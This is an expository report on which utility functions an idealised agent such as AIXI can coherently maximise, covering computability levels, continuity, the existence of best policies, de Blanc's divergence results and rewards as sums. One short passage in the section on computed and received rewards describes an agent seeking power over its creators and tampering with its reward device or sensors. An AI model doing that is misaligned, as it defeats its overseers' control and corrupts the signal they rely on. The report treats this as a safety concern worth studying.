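# Which utility functions an agent can have when its values are learned or generated

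## What makes a class of utility functions admissible

A utility function assigns each possible outcome a number for how good it is. In expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under uncertainty, an agent weights the utility of each outcome by its probability, adds up the results for each available act, and chooses an act with the highest total. Textbook problems specify the utility function in advance. Researchers in universal artificial intelligence (the mathematical study of ideal learning agents, usually with unlimited computing power) and agent foundations (the study of what beliefs, goals and choices are in an idealised agent) also study agents that acquire their utility function in other ways. Such an agent may infer the function from evidence, receive it piece by piece as rewards, or store it in a trained model. An agent cannot use some of these functions to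 make choices, because expected utilities do not exist, no policy is best, or no algorithm can estimate a policy's expected utility.

As a simple test case, suppose an agent can push a button once a day, forever, and a lamp shows whether each push registered. The agent could have any of three utility functions. *Ever* is 1 if some push registers and 0 otherwise. *Never* is 1 if no push registers and 0 otherwise. *Count* is a discounted count in which a push that registers on day t adds 2⁻ᵗ (1/2 on the first day, 1/4 on the second), up to a maximum of 1. If every push registers, an agent with Ever should push at least once, an agent with Never should never push, and an agent with Count should push every day.

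The cases differ when pushes register only with some probability. The agent must then average utility over possible futures, so it needs a way to find the utility of an endless future. Ten days of lamp readings determine Count to within 2⁻¹⁰, about a thousandth. They also determine Ever and Never if the lamp has lit. If the lamp has stayed dark, no finite number of daily readings can determine whether either is 0 or 1.

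### Histories, policies and values

In each time step, the agent takes an action and then receives a percept, which is the input from its sensors. The sequence of actions and percepts is the history, which may be finite (the record so far) or infinite (a complete future). A policy is a rule that gives the next action for every finite history. The agent's beliefs assign a probability to each possible next percept, given the history and the action just taken. Together, a policy and a set of beliefs determine the probabilities of whole histories. The value of the policy is the expected utility under those probabilities, V(π) = E[u(h)], where π is the policy, h the history and u the utility function. A policy's value can differ from the utility of every history it might produce. For example, the utility function Ever is 1 if the button ever registers a push and 0 otherwise. If the button accepts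 only one push and registers it with probability 0.3, the policy of pushing once has value 0.3.

Papers differ on what the utility function takes as input. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) defines utility over infinite sequences of percepts. De Blanc calls this perhaps the most philosophically questionable assumption in the paper, since it is like supposing that people care about their perceptions of their families and not about their families. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) also includes the agent's actions and allows histories that end. Neither choice gives the utility function direct access to parts of the world that leave no trace in the history.

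### Levels of computability

An algorithm can read only a finite part of an infinite history before it answers. De Blanc therefore calls a utility function computable if one algorithm can compute a lower bound on the utility from an initial stretch of the history, another can compute an upper bound, and both bounds converge to the true utility as the stretch grows. Demski's essay *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* expresses the same idea as a requirement that a program, given any margin of error, can read as much of the history as it needs, output the utility to within that margin, and halt.

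Demski's example is a variant of Ever that equals 10 if the agent presses the button on some day and −10 if it never does. A history can be written as a string of zeros with a 1 on the day of the press. A program can search for the 1 and print 10 when it finds it, but on the string 0000… the search never ends. No other program can compute the function either, because it would have to print −10 after reading finitely many zeros, and some history that contains a press begins with those same zeros.

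Three weaker notions cover functions of this kind. A function is lower semicomputable if an algorithm can produce a sequence of guesses that never go down and that converge to the right number. It is upper semicomputable if an algorithm can do the same with guesses that never go up. In both cases, one can't tell from the guesses how far they are from the right number. A function that is both lower and upper semicomputable is computable, since the two sequences close in on the number from either side. The weakest notion is limit computability, where the guesses converge but may move both up and down. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) compares a procedure of this type to an "anytime algorithm". One can stop it at any moment and get a preliminary answer, which will be good if the procedure has run long enough, but nobody can tell whether it has.

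The button utilities are on different levels. A fourth function, which is 1 if exactly one push ever registers and 0 otherwise, is on the remaining level.

| Utility function | Guesses of an algorithm as the days pass | Level |
|---|---|---|
| Count | The total so far, which after n days is at most 2⁻ⁿ too low | Computable |
| Ever | 0 until a push registers, then 1 for good | Lower semicomputable, not computable |
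| Never | 1 until a push registers, then 0 for good | Upper semicomputable, not computable |
| Exactly once | 0, then 1 after the first registered push, then 0 after a second | Limit computable, neither lower nor upper semicomputable |

"Pushes register on infinitely many days" lies higher still, since no sequence of guesses converges to the right answer on every history.

A computable utility function must also be continuous. If a program can find the utility to within a small margin after reading finitely many symbols, then the remaining symbols can change the utility only slightly. A utility function with this property at every infinite history is continuous. Lopez-Wild notes in *A Computable von Neumann-Morgenstern Representation Theorem* that all computable functions are continuous, which is a basic theorem of computable analysis. Count is continuous, but Ever and Never are each discontinuous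 at exactly one history of lamp readings, the one in which the lamp stays dark forever. Ever is lower semicomputable, so a lower semicomputable function need not be continuous.

### AIXI and its beliefs

The best-known agent in this framework is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000. Each percept AIXI receives consists of an observation, such as a camera image, and a reward, which is a real number. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) gives the example of chess, with a reward of +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 at all other times. AIXI does not know its environment, so it considers every program that could be producing its percepts. A program of length ℓ starts with weight 2^(−ℓ), which favours short programs, and AIXI discards it once its output conflicts with the history. AIXI averages the total future reward over the remaining programs and takes the action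 with the highest average, assuming it will choose its later actions in the same way.

More recent work describes these beliefs as a universal mixture, a weighted sum of all lower semicomputable hypotheses about the environment, with more weight on those that have shorter programs. Lower semicomputability is necessary here. One can list all programs that make probabilistic predictions, but Wyeth and Hutter point out that no algorithm can pick out the ones that predict forever, so the mixture has to include hypotheses that stop predicting.

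For this reason, AIXI's beliefs form a semimeasure rather than an ordinary probability distribution. In an ordinary distribution, the probabilities of all one-symbol continuations of a sequence add up to the probability of the sequence. In a semimeasure ν, they may add up to less: ν(x) ≥ Σₐ ν(xa), where x is the sequence so far and a ranges over the possible next symbols. For example, a hypothesis could assign probability 0.5 to a certain week of lamp readings, 0.2 to that week followed by a lit lamp, and 0.2 to that week followed by a dark lamp. The remaining 0.1 is not assigned to any continuation.

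AIXI maximises a sum of rewards, which is one particular kind of utility function. Mennen (2012), in *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI*, discussed replacing that sum with a single utility for the whole sequence of actions and observations. Wyeth and Hutter later defined a version of AIXI for any continuous utility function. In the note *AIXI with general utility functions*, Wyeth describes their treatment as apparently the first that is general and rigorous, but warns that the conference paper lacks complete proofs.

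### Three tests

In the rest of this report, a class of utility functions is admissible if expected utility exists for every function in the class, a best or nearly best policy exists, and an algorithm can at least approximate the values of policies. Decision theorists usually use the term differently, calling an option admissible when no other option dominates it.

**Existence of expected utility.** All the button utilities lie between 0 and 1, and a bounded utility function always has an expectation if the agent's beliefs assign probabilities in the ordinary way. De Blanc shows that if a utility function is unbounded and computable, and the agent gives positive probability to every computable environment, as AIXI does, then the expected utility of every policy is infinite or undefined, which leaves the agent no basis for preferring one policy to another.

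**Existence of a best policy.** Suppose that the button accepts only one push, and that a push on day t registers with probability 1 − 1/t. With Ever as its utility function, an agent does better the later it pushes but gets nothing if it never pushes, so no policy is best. Wyeth and Hutter give an example with the same structure, in which first pressing the button at time t gives a utility of exactly 1 − 1/t. This utility function is lower semicomputable, because an algorithm can guess 0 until the press and then raise its guess. Lower semicomputability therefore does not guarantee that a best policy exists.

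Count does have a best policy for the same button, which is to push it on day 2. A push then is worth 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125, compared with about 0.083 on day 3 and less on each later day. The difference comes from continuity. When there are finitely many actions and percepts, a continuous utility function always has a best policy, because the possible gain from further delay shrinks to zero. Similarly, Leike and Hutter state that with rewards, every environment in AIXI's class has an optimal policy if the rewards are bounded, the discount factors have a finite sum, and the sets of actions and percepts are finite. Continuity is sufficient but not necessary. Never is discontinuous, yet it has a best policy under any ordinary probabilities over finitely many actions and percepts, because the chance of a clean record over n days can only fall as n grows.

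This test is much easier to pass if a nearly best policy is enough. When a utility function is bounded, the values of all policies have a least upper bound, and by definition, for any margin, some policy comes within that margin of the bound. For example, an agent with Ever can wait until day 1,001 and fall less than a thousandth short of the bound. It is harder to determine whether an algorithm can find such a policy.

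**Approximation of values.** Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal of a perfect agent should be at least limit computable, because an ordinary computer cannot approach anything above that level. They show that in a known environment that assigns ordinary probabilities, with a computable discount, policies within any margin of the best are computable. Values under the utility function Ever are harder to approximate, even with computable beliefs. A policy's value is then the chance that a push ever registers. The chance that one registers within n days rises towards this value as n grows, but in general no algorithm can compute how large the remaining gap is.

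The problem is harder for every utility function when the agent has AIXI's beliefs. Leike and Hutter prove that AIXI itself is not computable. If it were, an environment could simulate AIXI and give a reward of 0 as long as the agent acts as the simulation predicts, then a reward of 1 at every step after the first deviation. AIXI would in time learn to expect no reward from its own policy, but a fixed share of its belief would stay on an environment that rewards deviation. Deviating would then have a higher expected reward, which contradicts the assumption that AIXI's policy is optimal.

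Whether AIXI is limit computable depends on its lifetime and on how value is defined. Hutter's overview describes the version with a fixed finite lifetime as limit computable. Leike and Hutter later found that the infinite-horizon version, as originally defined, is not. For at least one choice of the universal machine that underlies the mixture, even its nearly optimal policies are not limit computable. The original definition counts only rewards in histories that continue forever. If the value also includes rewards received before a history breaks off, there is a limit-computable policy within any given margin of the best. Exact optimality is harder to reach than near-optimality because two actions may have the same value, and we can't establish that two numbers are equal just by improving our estimates of them.

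### Learned utility functions and closure

A utility function that somebody writes down has to be checked against these tests only once. When an agent learns or generates its utility function, checking the inputs to that process is not enough. The class must be closed under the process, meaning that if the inputs belong to the class, the output must too.

When the environment supplies rewards, the agent's utility function is a fixed sum over the history, and the agent has to learn which rewards will come. The sum over any finite stretch is finite, but without discounting the total can be infinite. A count of registered pushes, for example, is infinite on the history in which every push registers. A trained model is a finite program that returns a number for each finite history it can process, but those numbers need not converge as the history grows. Beren Millidge's 2023 essay *AGI will have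 learnt utility functions* makes the case for expecting goals of this kind, and Wyeth and Hutter cite it as a reason to study agents with adjustable goals.

Closure is least obvious when a utility function is inferred from evidence, though it holds in one idealised setting. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent whose preferences between gambles satisfy certain axioms, such as transitivity, acts as if it maximised the expectation of some utility function. Their theorem does not in general give a way to find that function. Lopez-Wild adds the assumption that the preferences are "computable continuous", which means roughly that for any simple gamble an algorithm can enumerate what the agent likes more and what it likes less. An algorithm can then compute a utility function from the preferences, and that function is itself computable. However, this method starts from a complete set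 of preferences, while a learning agent has only a finite history and a set of candidate utility functions with probabilities attached.

Uncertainty over candidate utility functions can take the result out of the class. Suppose an agent has two candidates: u₁ is 1 if the agent pushes the button on day one and 0 otherwise, and u₂ is the reverse. Both are computable from a single action. The agent's evidence is a warning light that never flashes if u₁ is correct and flashes each day with probability 1/2 if u₂ is correct. Starting from even odds, the weight on u₁ after n days without a flash is 2ⁿ/(2ⁿ + 1), which is above 0.999 after ten days. A single flash reduces it to zero. An algorithm can compute these weights exactly on any given day.

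Define the agent's utility as the average of the candidates under the weights it ends up with: u(h) = w₁(h)u₁(h) + w₂(h)u₂(h). Over an infinite history, w₁ is 1 if the light never flashes and 0 if it ever does, which is the function Never with a light in place of a button. If the agent pushed on day one, u equals Never, and otherwise it equals Ever. So u is discontinuous and only limit computable, even though both candidates are computable and the weights come from a routine application of Bayes' rule. If the agent instead scores each day with the weights it has on that day, and discounts the daily scores as Count does, the total is computable.

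## What computability and boundedness rule out

Events far enough in the future can make almost no difference to the value of a computable utility function. This excludes some simple goals, such as wanting a lamp to light at some point, no matter when. An agent with AIXI's beliefs must also have a bounded utility function or give up something else.

### Computable utility functions are continuous

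Suppose a program computes u, and we use it to find u(h) to within 0.005 for some infinite history h. The program halts, so it has read only finitely many symbols of h, say the first n. Take any other history h′ that starts with the same n symbols. The program reads the same symbols on h′ and prints the same number. That number is within 0.005 of both u(h) and u(h′), so what happens after the first n symbols can change the utility by at most 0.01. The same argument works for every margin and every history, so u is continuous.

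Here n may depend on the history. If there are finitely many actions and percepts, the same n works for all histories, a stronger property called uniform continuity. For a given margin, the finite histories after which the program still has to read another symbol form a tree. Each history has finitely many one-symbol continuations, so by Kőnig's lemma, if the tree were infinite, it would contain an infinite path. The program would never halt on that path, which contradicts the assumption that it computes u. The tree is therefore finite, and its depth gives a horizon H by which the program has halted on every history.

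*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives an algorithm that finds H. It runs the utility program on every history of length 1, then of length 2, and so on, and stops at the first length where every run finishes without reading past the end of its history. With a button and a lamp there are four possibilities a day (push or no push, lit or dark), so checking every ten-day history takes about a million runs. H can still be small. For Count, the discounted number of registered pushes, seven days are enough for a margin of 0.01, because all later pushes together add at most 2⁻⁷, or about 0.008.

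The horizon can fail to exist if there are infinitely many percepts. Suppose the first percept is a whole number k of any size, and the utility is 1 if the lamp lights on day k and 0 otherwise. A program can read k, wait for day k and print the answer, but no single H is long enough for every k. A computable utility function can also be unbounded in this setting, since the utility could be k itself. With finitely many actions and percepts, it is always bounded, because there are finitely many histories of length H and each fixes the utility to within the margin.

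Yang and colleagues use the horizon to show that an agent can learn to pursue any computable utility function in an unknown environment with finitely many states. By their standard, PAC-learnability ("probably approximately correct"), an algorithm must find a policy within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ, for any margin ε and failure probability δ, using a number of samples that depends only on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. Their algorithm computes H, treats every history of up to H steps as a separate state, gives the approximate utility as a reward at step H, and applies a known learning method for problems of fixed length. The number of histories grows exponentially with H, and the definition sets no polynomial limit on the number of samples, so the result shows only that such learning is possible in principle.

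### Goals that depend on the whole future

*Ever* (1 if a push ever registers) and *Never* (1 if none does) both jump at the history in which the lamp stays dark forever. *Infinitely often*, which is 1 if the lamp lights on infinitely many days and 0 otherwise, jumps at every history, because any finite record is compatible with either value.

An algorithm can approximate Ever from below and Never from above, but it can't approximate Infinitely often from either direction. From below, it can never raise its guess above 0, because the lamp might stay dark from then on. From above, it can never lower its guess below 1, because the lamp might light every day from then on.

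Letting the guesses move in both directions doesn't help either. Suppose an algorithm's guesses converged to the right answer on every history. If the lamp stayed dark, the guesses would converge to 0, so we can keep it dark until the guess falls below 1/4. If the lamp were then lit every day, the guesses would converge to 1, so we can keep lighting it until the guess rises above 3/4. Repeating these two phases forever produces a history on which the guesses never converge.

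Goals of this kind are also hard to learn. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (2021), an earlier paper by Yang, Littman and Carbin, studies goals written in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the lamp eventually lights". They prove that a goal in this language is PAC-learnable if and only if it is finitary, meaning that a fixed number of steps settles whether a history satisfies it. Ever, Never and Infinitely often are not finitary.

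Suppose that on each day a machine runs, it lights the lamp with probability p, breaks down for good with probability q, and otherwise does nothing. The chance that the lamp ever lights is p/(p + q). If p is two in a million and q is one in a million, this chance is 2/3. For a second machine with the two numbers swapped, it is 1/3. An agent with Ever should care a great deal which machine it uses, but it would have to run either one for about 330,000 days on average before the lamp lit or the machine broke. Smaller probabilities make the wait longer, so no number of trials fixed in advance is enough to tell all such pairs of machines apart. An agent that discounts as Count does can ignore the problem, because both machines are worth almost nothing to it.

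Computability is not strictly necessary for learning. Yang and colleagues describe a utility function that is 0 on the sequence abaabaaab…, in which the runs of a's keep getting longer, and 1 on every other sequence. The function is discontinuous at that sequence, so it is not computable. But a process with finitely many states has probability zero of producing the sequence, so a learner can disregard it. Yang and colleagues know of no utility function in the literature that is learnable for a similar reason.

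Researchers disagree about whether the excluded goals matter. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions*, Demski treats the button example as a reason to drop the computability requirement. Vanessa Kosoy, reviewing the essay, questions whether agents need uncomputable utility functions at all. Lexicographic preferences, in which one good matters only when options tie on another, are excluded for a different reason: no single real-valued utility function represents them over gambles.

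### Why continuity guarantees a best policy

A continuous function on a closed interval has a maximum, and a similar argument shows that an agent with a continuous utility function has a best policy. Lattimore and Hutter (2011) prove this for discounted rewards in *Time Consistent Discounting*. Wyeth and Hutter use a similar argument for any continuous utility function. The steps below assume that there are finitely many actions and percepts, and that the agent's beliefs form an ordinary probability distribution.

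If two policies agree for the first H steps, where H is the horizon for a margin ε, they lead to the same probabilities for everything that happens in those steps. Later events change the utility by at most ε, so the values of the two policies differ by at most ε.

Let V* be the least upper bound on the values of all policies, and take a sequence of policies whose values approach V*. There are finitely many actions, so infinitely many policies in the sequence start with the same action. Infinitely many of these also agree on how to respond to each possible first percept, because there are only finitely many ways to respond. Repeating this argument for each later step gives a policy π that, for every n, agrees with infinitely many policies in the sequence for the first n steps.

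Therefore, π is a best policy. For any ε, it agrees for H steps with policies whose values are as close to V* as we like, so its own value is at least V* − ε. Since this holds for every ε, its value is V*. This construction relies on a property called compactness, which the space of infinite histories also has.

The construction works only if the agent has finitely many actions to choose from. Suppose an agent can name any positive whole number n on the first day and receives a utility of 1 − 1/n. Its utility function is computable and continuous, but a larger number always gives more utility, so no choice is optimal. Lattimore and Hutter note that without the assumption of finitely many actions, one would have to use nearly optimal policies. They also assume that the expected discounted reward still to come shrinks to zero over time, which always holds when the discount factors have a finite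 sum. Without this second assumption, even nearly optimal policies may not exist.

If an algorithm can approximate a bounded utility function from above, a best policy exists even if the function is not continuous. Let uₙ be the algorithm's estimate after n steps, which is never below the true utility, and construct π as before. The expectation of uₙ under π is the same as under the policies that π agrees with for n steps. Under each of those policies, it is at least the policy's value, and these values come arbitrarily close to V*. The expectation of uₙ under π is therefore at least V* for every n. As n grows, this expectation falls towards the value of π, so the value of π is also at least V*.

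This argument depends on upper semicontinuity, which means that the utility may jump up but not down at the limit of a sequence of histories. In economics, *Utility Maximization Under Endogenous Uncertainty* (2025) gives a version of this condition for choices that affect the probabilities of the outcomes, and uses it to prove that expected utility is upper semicontinuous. In operations research, *Decision Problems with Expected Utility Critera, I* studies arbitrary utility functions on sequences of states, with finitely many actions at each stage. It develops counterparts of positive and negative dynamic programming, in which the rewards are all gains or all losses.

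A function that an algorithm can approximate from below must be lower semicontinuous, but it can still jump down at a limit, as Ever does. Wyeth and Hutter therefore assume both continuity and lower semicomputability in their theorem on approximating the values of policies.

### When waiting is always better

In Wyeth and Hutter's example of a utility function without a best policy, an agent gets utility 1 − 1/t if it first presses a button on day t, and 0 if it never presses it. Waiting until day 2 gives 0.5, until day 10 gives 0.9, and until day 100 gives 0.99.

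If the agent picks day t, day t + 1 is better by 1/(t(t + 1)). Policies can have values arbitrarily close to 1 but never equal to 1, so none is best. Choosing the day at random doesn't help, because an average of numbers below 1 is also below 1.

The compactness argument fails here because the utility function is discontinuous at the policy "never press". The policies "first press on day 1", "first press on day 2", and so on agree with "never press" for longer and longer, and their values rise towards 1, but never pressing has value 0. If never pressing were worth 1 instead, the function would be continuous, and never pressing would be the best policy.

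Nearly best policies do exist. Pressing on day 1,000 is worth 0.999, which is within 0.001 of the upper bound. But an agent that reconsiders every morning and accepts any policy within 0.001 of the bound may never press. On day 1,000 it can press, but it can also decide to wait until day 2,000, which is acceptable too and slightly better. If it keeps choosing a later date, it gets nothing. It can avoid this by pressing on the first day when the value of pressing is within 0.001 of the bound.

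Discounting is another way to make the agent stop waiting. In a very similar environment from Lattimore and Hutter, an agent that moves on for t steps and then stops receives a reward of (t + 1)/(t + 2). With a geometric discount factor γ between 0 and 1, the value of stopping after t steps is

V(t) = γᵗ (t + 1)/(t + 2).

This has a maximum, because γᵗ eventually falls faster than the fraction rises. For γ = 0.9 the best choice is t = 2, and for γ = 0.999 it is t = 30. In general the agent waits for roughly 1/√(1 − γ) steps. But the agent now has a different goal. With γ = 0.9 it takes a reward of 0.75, when it could have had 0.99 by waiting for 98 steps.

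Under some forms of discounting, an agent may never stop to collect a reward. Lattimore and Hutter consider an agent that always looks two steps ahead and ignores everything later. At the start it can stop for a reward of 1/2, or move on and stop at the next step for 2/3, so it moves on. At the next step, a still better reward is one step further away, so it changes its plan and moves on again. It does this forever and receives nothing. The agent is time-inconsistent, meaning that its ranking of two future rewards changes as they get closer. Among discount schemes that depend only on how far away a reward is, geometric discounting is the only one that never causes such changes of plan.

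Something like discounting also works for goals that are not sums of rewards. Yang and colleagues analyse geometric linear temporal logic, a variant in which a goal can expire at each step with a fixed probability. Suppose the goal is for the lamp to light before the goal expires, which has probability 0.01 each day. The utility is then 1 if the lamp lights on the first day and about 0.5 if it first lights on day 70. This replacement for Ever is computable, and histories that agree for 688 days differ in utility by at most 0.001. So the agent is almost indifferent to whether a lamp that has been dark for two years ever lights.

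### Unbounded utilities under broad beliefs

The button utilities and the waiting examples are bounded, so their expected utilities exist. Whether an unbounded utility function has an expected utility depends on the agent's beliefs. Let *Jackpot* be 4ⁿ if the lamp first lights on day n, and 0 if it never lights. If the agent is certain that the lamp lights with probability 0.8 each day, independently of other days, Jackpot has an expected utility of 16. If the agent is certain that the probability is 1/2 instead, the lamp first lights on day n with probability 2⁻ⁿ. Day n then contributes 2⁻ⁿ × 4ⁿ = 2ⁿ to the expectation, and the contributions sum to infinity.

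An agent with AIXI's beliefs is not certain of either hypothesis. It gives some weight to every computable hypothesis, including "the lamp stays dark until day n and then lights" for each n. A program for this hypothesis consists of a fixed part and the number n. Writing n takes about log₂ n bits, and about 2 log₂ n bits are enough to write n and mark where it ends. If the fixed part takes 100 bits, the weight of the hypothesis is at least about 2⁻¹⁰⁰/n².

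| Day n | Weight, at least about | Utility 4ⁿ | Weight × utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8 × 10⁻³³ | 1 × 10⁶ | 8 × 10⁻²⁷ |
| 50 | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1 × 10³⁰ | 0.0004 |
| 56 | 3 × 10⁻³⁴ | 5 × 10³³ | 1.3 |
| 60 | 2 × 10⁻³⁴ | 1 × 10³⁶ | 291 |
| 100 | 8 × 10⁻³⁵ | 2 × 10⁶⁰ | 1 × 10²⁶ |

From day 56 on, every product is greater than 1, so the sum is infinite. A longer fixed part would only delay this. Between days 10 and 100, the weight falls by a factor of 100 while the utility grows by a factor of about 10⁵⁴.

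A utility function that grows slowly has the same problem. Suppose lighting the lamp for the first time on day d is worth only log₂ d. A program can still take a small number n, calculate 2^(4ⁿ), and first light the lamp on that day, which is worth 4ⁿ. This program doesn't need to be any longer than before. More generally, if an algorithm can find, for any given number, a history whose utility exceeds it, then short programs can produce those histories.

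*Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (de Blanc, 2007) turns this into a theorem about a single choice. The environment is an unknown function from whole numbers to whole numbers. The agent knows the outputs for some inputs, chooses an input, and gets a utility that depends on the output. The agent gives positive probability to every computable function that fits what it knows. De Blanc proves that if the utility function is computable and unbounded, no untried input has a convergent expected utility. Expected utility always converges when the utility function is bounded, so for a computable utility function, it converges if and only if the function is bounded.

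The theorem also covers agents that penalise complicated hypotheses much more heavily than AIXI does. The agent's probabilities only have to stay above some positive computable function. If that function shrinks very fast, a utility of 4ⁿ may not grow fast enough to offset it, so de Blanc uses a faster-growing function, B(n). This is the largest number that any of the first n programs prints, counting only programs that halt. B is a relative of the busy beaver function, and it exceeds every computable function infinitely often. De Blanc matches these programs with hypotheses that yield a utility of at least B(n). Infinitely often, this utility is greater than one divided by the probability of the hypothesis, so infinitely many terms in the expectation have size at least 1 and the series cannot converge. The argument works even though no algorithm can compute B, because each hypothesis is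 computable by itself.

De Blanc's 2009 paper extends the result to policies and infinite sequences of percepts, and weakens the condition on the utility function. An algorithm only needs to provide arbitrarily large lower bounds on the utility for some finite records. De Blanc calls such a function computably unbounded from above. Jackpot meets this condition because its utility is known to be 4ⁿ once the lamp lights on day n. It isn't computable, since it jumps at the history in which the lamp stays dark. The weaker condition matters when there are finitely many actions and percepts, because every computable utility function is then bounded and the theorem only excludes functions such as Jackpot.

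More evidence doesn't solve the problem. For any finite record of evidence, some hypotheses predict the whole record and imply enormous utilities afterward. Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the evidence with certainty, so the same argument applies.

### Infinite and undefined expectations

For a utility function that is computably unbounded from above, the theorem does not settle whether a policy's expected utility is infinite or undefined. For a non-negative function such as Jackpot, it is +∞, because the partial sums never decrease, whatever the order of the terms. All policies then have the same expected utility, including policies that an agent with Jackpot should clearly avoid.

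Suppose the lamp can also light up red, and that a first red light on day n is worth −4ⁿ. The hypotheses with green lights contribute +∞ and those with red lights contribute −∞, so the result depends on the order of the terms. The partial sums grow without limit if we take enough green terms before each red one, and fall without limit if we do the reverse. De Blanc shows that the expectation is undefined whenever a utility function is computably unbounded in both directions, so we can't even say that the policies are tied.

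Some of the infinite terms are the same for every policy, because the hypotheses in de Blanc's proof produce their percepts regardless of what the agent does. Cancelling these terms is not enough to compare every pair of policies, because the agent also considers hypotheses in which the jackpot depends on its first action. If two policies start with different actions, one does better by arbitrarily large amounts under some of these hypotheses, and the other does under others. The expected difference between the policies is then undefined, even though Jackpot is never negative.

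### What it costs to restore expectations

De Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem. One is to consider fewer hypotheses, but then the agent's beliefs have to suit its utility function. For Jackpot, the agent would have to rule out the hypothesis that the lamp lights with probability 1/2 each day, because any positive weight on it makes the expectation infinite. The same holds for every constant daily probability above 0 and up to 3/4. An agent certain that this probability is 0.8 has a finite expectation, but no evidence can correct its belief, so after 99 dark days it still expects the lamp to light the next day with probability 0.8.

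Another is to use an uncomputable utility function. De Blanc's example is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that prints a given sequence. It is unbounded, but de Blanc states that every policy has a finite expected utility. This is true for the paper's sample prior, in which the i-th program has a weight proportional to 2⁻ⁱ. That program's output has a complexity of the order of log i, and the sum of 2⁻ⁱ log i is finite. It is not true for AIXI's weights, which fall more slowly. Up to a constant factor, "the lamp first lights on day n" has a weight of at least 1/(n (log n)²), while the complexity of the resulting sequence is typically about log n. The products are about 1/(n log n), and their sum is infinite.

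If the utility function depends on something other than percepts, the theorem does not apply, but expected utilities might still not exist, depending on the function.

De Blanc considers a bounded utility function perhaps the simplest solution. One way to get a bound is to discount bounded rewards. Another is to rescale the utilities, for example by replacing Jackpot's 4ⁿ with 4ⁿ/(1 + 4ⁿ). Rescaling keeps the order of outcomes but changes the agent's attitude to risk. A first light on day 5 is now worth about 0.999, and one on day 10 about 0.999999. With the original utilities, the agent would give up a certain light on day 5 for a 1% chance of one on day 10 and nothing otherwise, but after rescaling it would refuse even a 99% chance.

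A bound ensures that expected utilities exist, but not that there is a best policy. The rescaled Jackpot is still 0 if the lamp never lights and close to 1 if it first lights very late. If the agent can choose the day it first lights, a later day is always better, as in Wyeth and Hutter's example.

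## Utilities built up from rewards, one step at a time

In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which agents learn from rewards, the agent receives a numerical reward at each step rather than a utility for a whole future. The utility of a history is the sum of these rewards, usually with less weight on later ones. Some utility functions cannot arise this way, and which ones are ruled out depends on whether rewards can be based on the whole history so far or only on the agent's current situation.

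### Computed rewards and received rewards

A designer can give the agent a rule that computes each reward from the history so far. *Count*, for example, comes from the rule "2⁻ᵗ if a push registers on day t". Alternatively, the environment can send the reward as part of the percept, as it does for AIXI. The agent then only has to read the reward in each percept, weight it and add it to the total, but it doesn't know in advance which events lead to high rewards.

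A received reward is part of the history, so an algorithm can also compute it from the history so far, and the results below cover both cases. An agent with the rule for Count only has to learn how its pushes affect the lamp, while AIXI also has to learn what produces reward. AIXI may start with one hypothesis on which each lit lamp gives a reward of 1 and another on which each push does. If it pushes but the lamp stays dark and the reward is 0, it discards the second. Leike and Hutter define a hypothesis as a probability assignment over whole percepts, observation and reward together, so AIXI learns to predict rewards the same way it learns to predict camera images.

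Evidence never completely settles what produces reward. "The reward follows the lamp for 1,000 days and then does the opposite" fits the first 1,000 days as well as "the reward follows the lamp". If the exception adds 20 bits to the program, the longer hypothesis starts with about a millionth of the weight of the shorter one, and no observation in those 1,000 days changes this ratio.

Wyeth and Hutter make the reward an optional part of the percept, partly out of concern that an agent maximising received rewards would seek power at its creators' expense, whatever rewards they chose to give. Such an agent gains from anything that raises the numbers it receives, even if it only alters the device that sends them. Computed rewards reduce this problem but don't remove it. An agent with Count can't gain by altering a reward signal, but it can gain by rewiring the lamp so that every push appears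 to register.

### Which utility functions are sums of rewards

Wyeth and Hutter do not characterise the utility functions that are sums of rewards. The characterisation below is a short derivation from the definitions, not a published theorem. It assumes finitely many actions and percepts, infinite histories and, for now, no discounting.

A non-negative utility function is lower semicomputable if and only if it is a sum of non-negative rewards that an algorithm can compute from the history so far, with a finite total on every history.

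One direction is immediate. If the rewards are computable and never negative, their running total never falls and converges to the utility, so each total approximates the utility from below.

For the other direction, suppose an algorithm approximates u from below. After t steps of the history, run it for t steps of computation, and stop it if it tries to read a symbol that does not exist yet. Let bₜ be its highest guess so far, or 0 if it has made no positive guess. The algorithm would make the same guesses on every continuation of the history, so bₜ is a lower bound on the utility of all of them. As t grows, bₜ never falls, and it converges to u. Now pay out each increase as a reward:

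rₜ = bₜ − bₜ₋₁, with b₀ = 0.

The first n rewards add up to bₙ, so the total over the infinite history is u. For *Ever*, the bound is 0 until a push registers and 1 afterwards, so the reward is 1 when the first push registers and 0 at all other times.

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) uses the same subtraction for utility functions on finite histories, defining the reward for a new step as the utility of the history with that step minus its utility without it. A function on infinite histories assigns no utility to an unfinished history, so the derivation above uses the best available lower bound instead.

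If rewards can also be negative, the convergent sums of computable rewards are the limit computable utility functions, since an algorithm can give each change in its guess, up or down, as a reward. The computable utility functions are those that can be written as such a sum with a computable bound on the tail. That is, for any margin, an algorithm can find a number of steps after which the remaining rewards change the total by less than that margin on every history. A program can then compute the utility to within the margin by adding up the rewards for that many steps. Conversely, a program that computes u produces upper and lower bounds that converge to u, and the rewards can be the changes in the midpoint of these bounds. The remaining rewards then never change the total by more than half the gap between the bounds.

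| Utility function | Rewards | Property of the sum |
|---|---|---|
| Count | 2⁻ᵗ for a push that registers on day t | At most 2⁻ⁿ still to come after day n |
| Ever | 1 for the first registered push | Only gains, with no limit on when they come |
| *Never* | 1 on day 1, −1 for the first registered push | Only losses after the initial payment |
| *Exactly once* | 1 for the first registered push, −1 for the second | Gains and losses, with no limit on when they come |
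| *Infinitely often* | None | |

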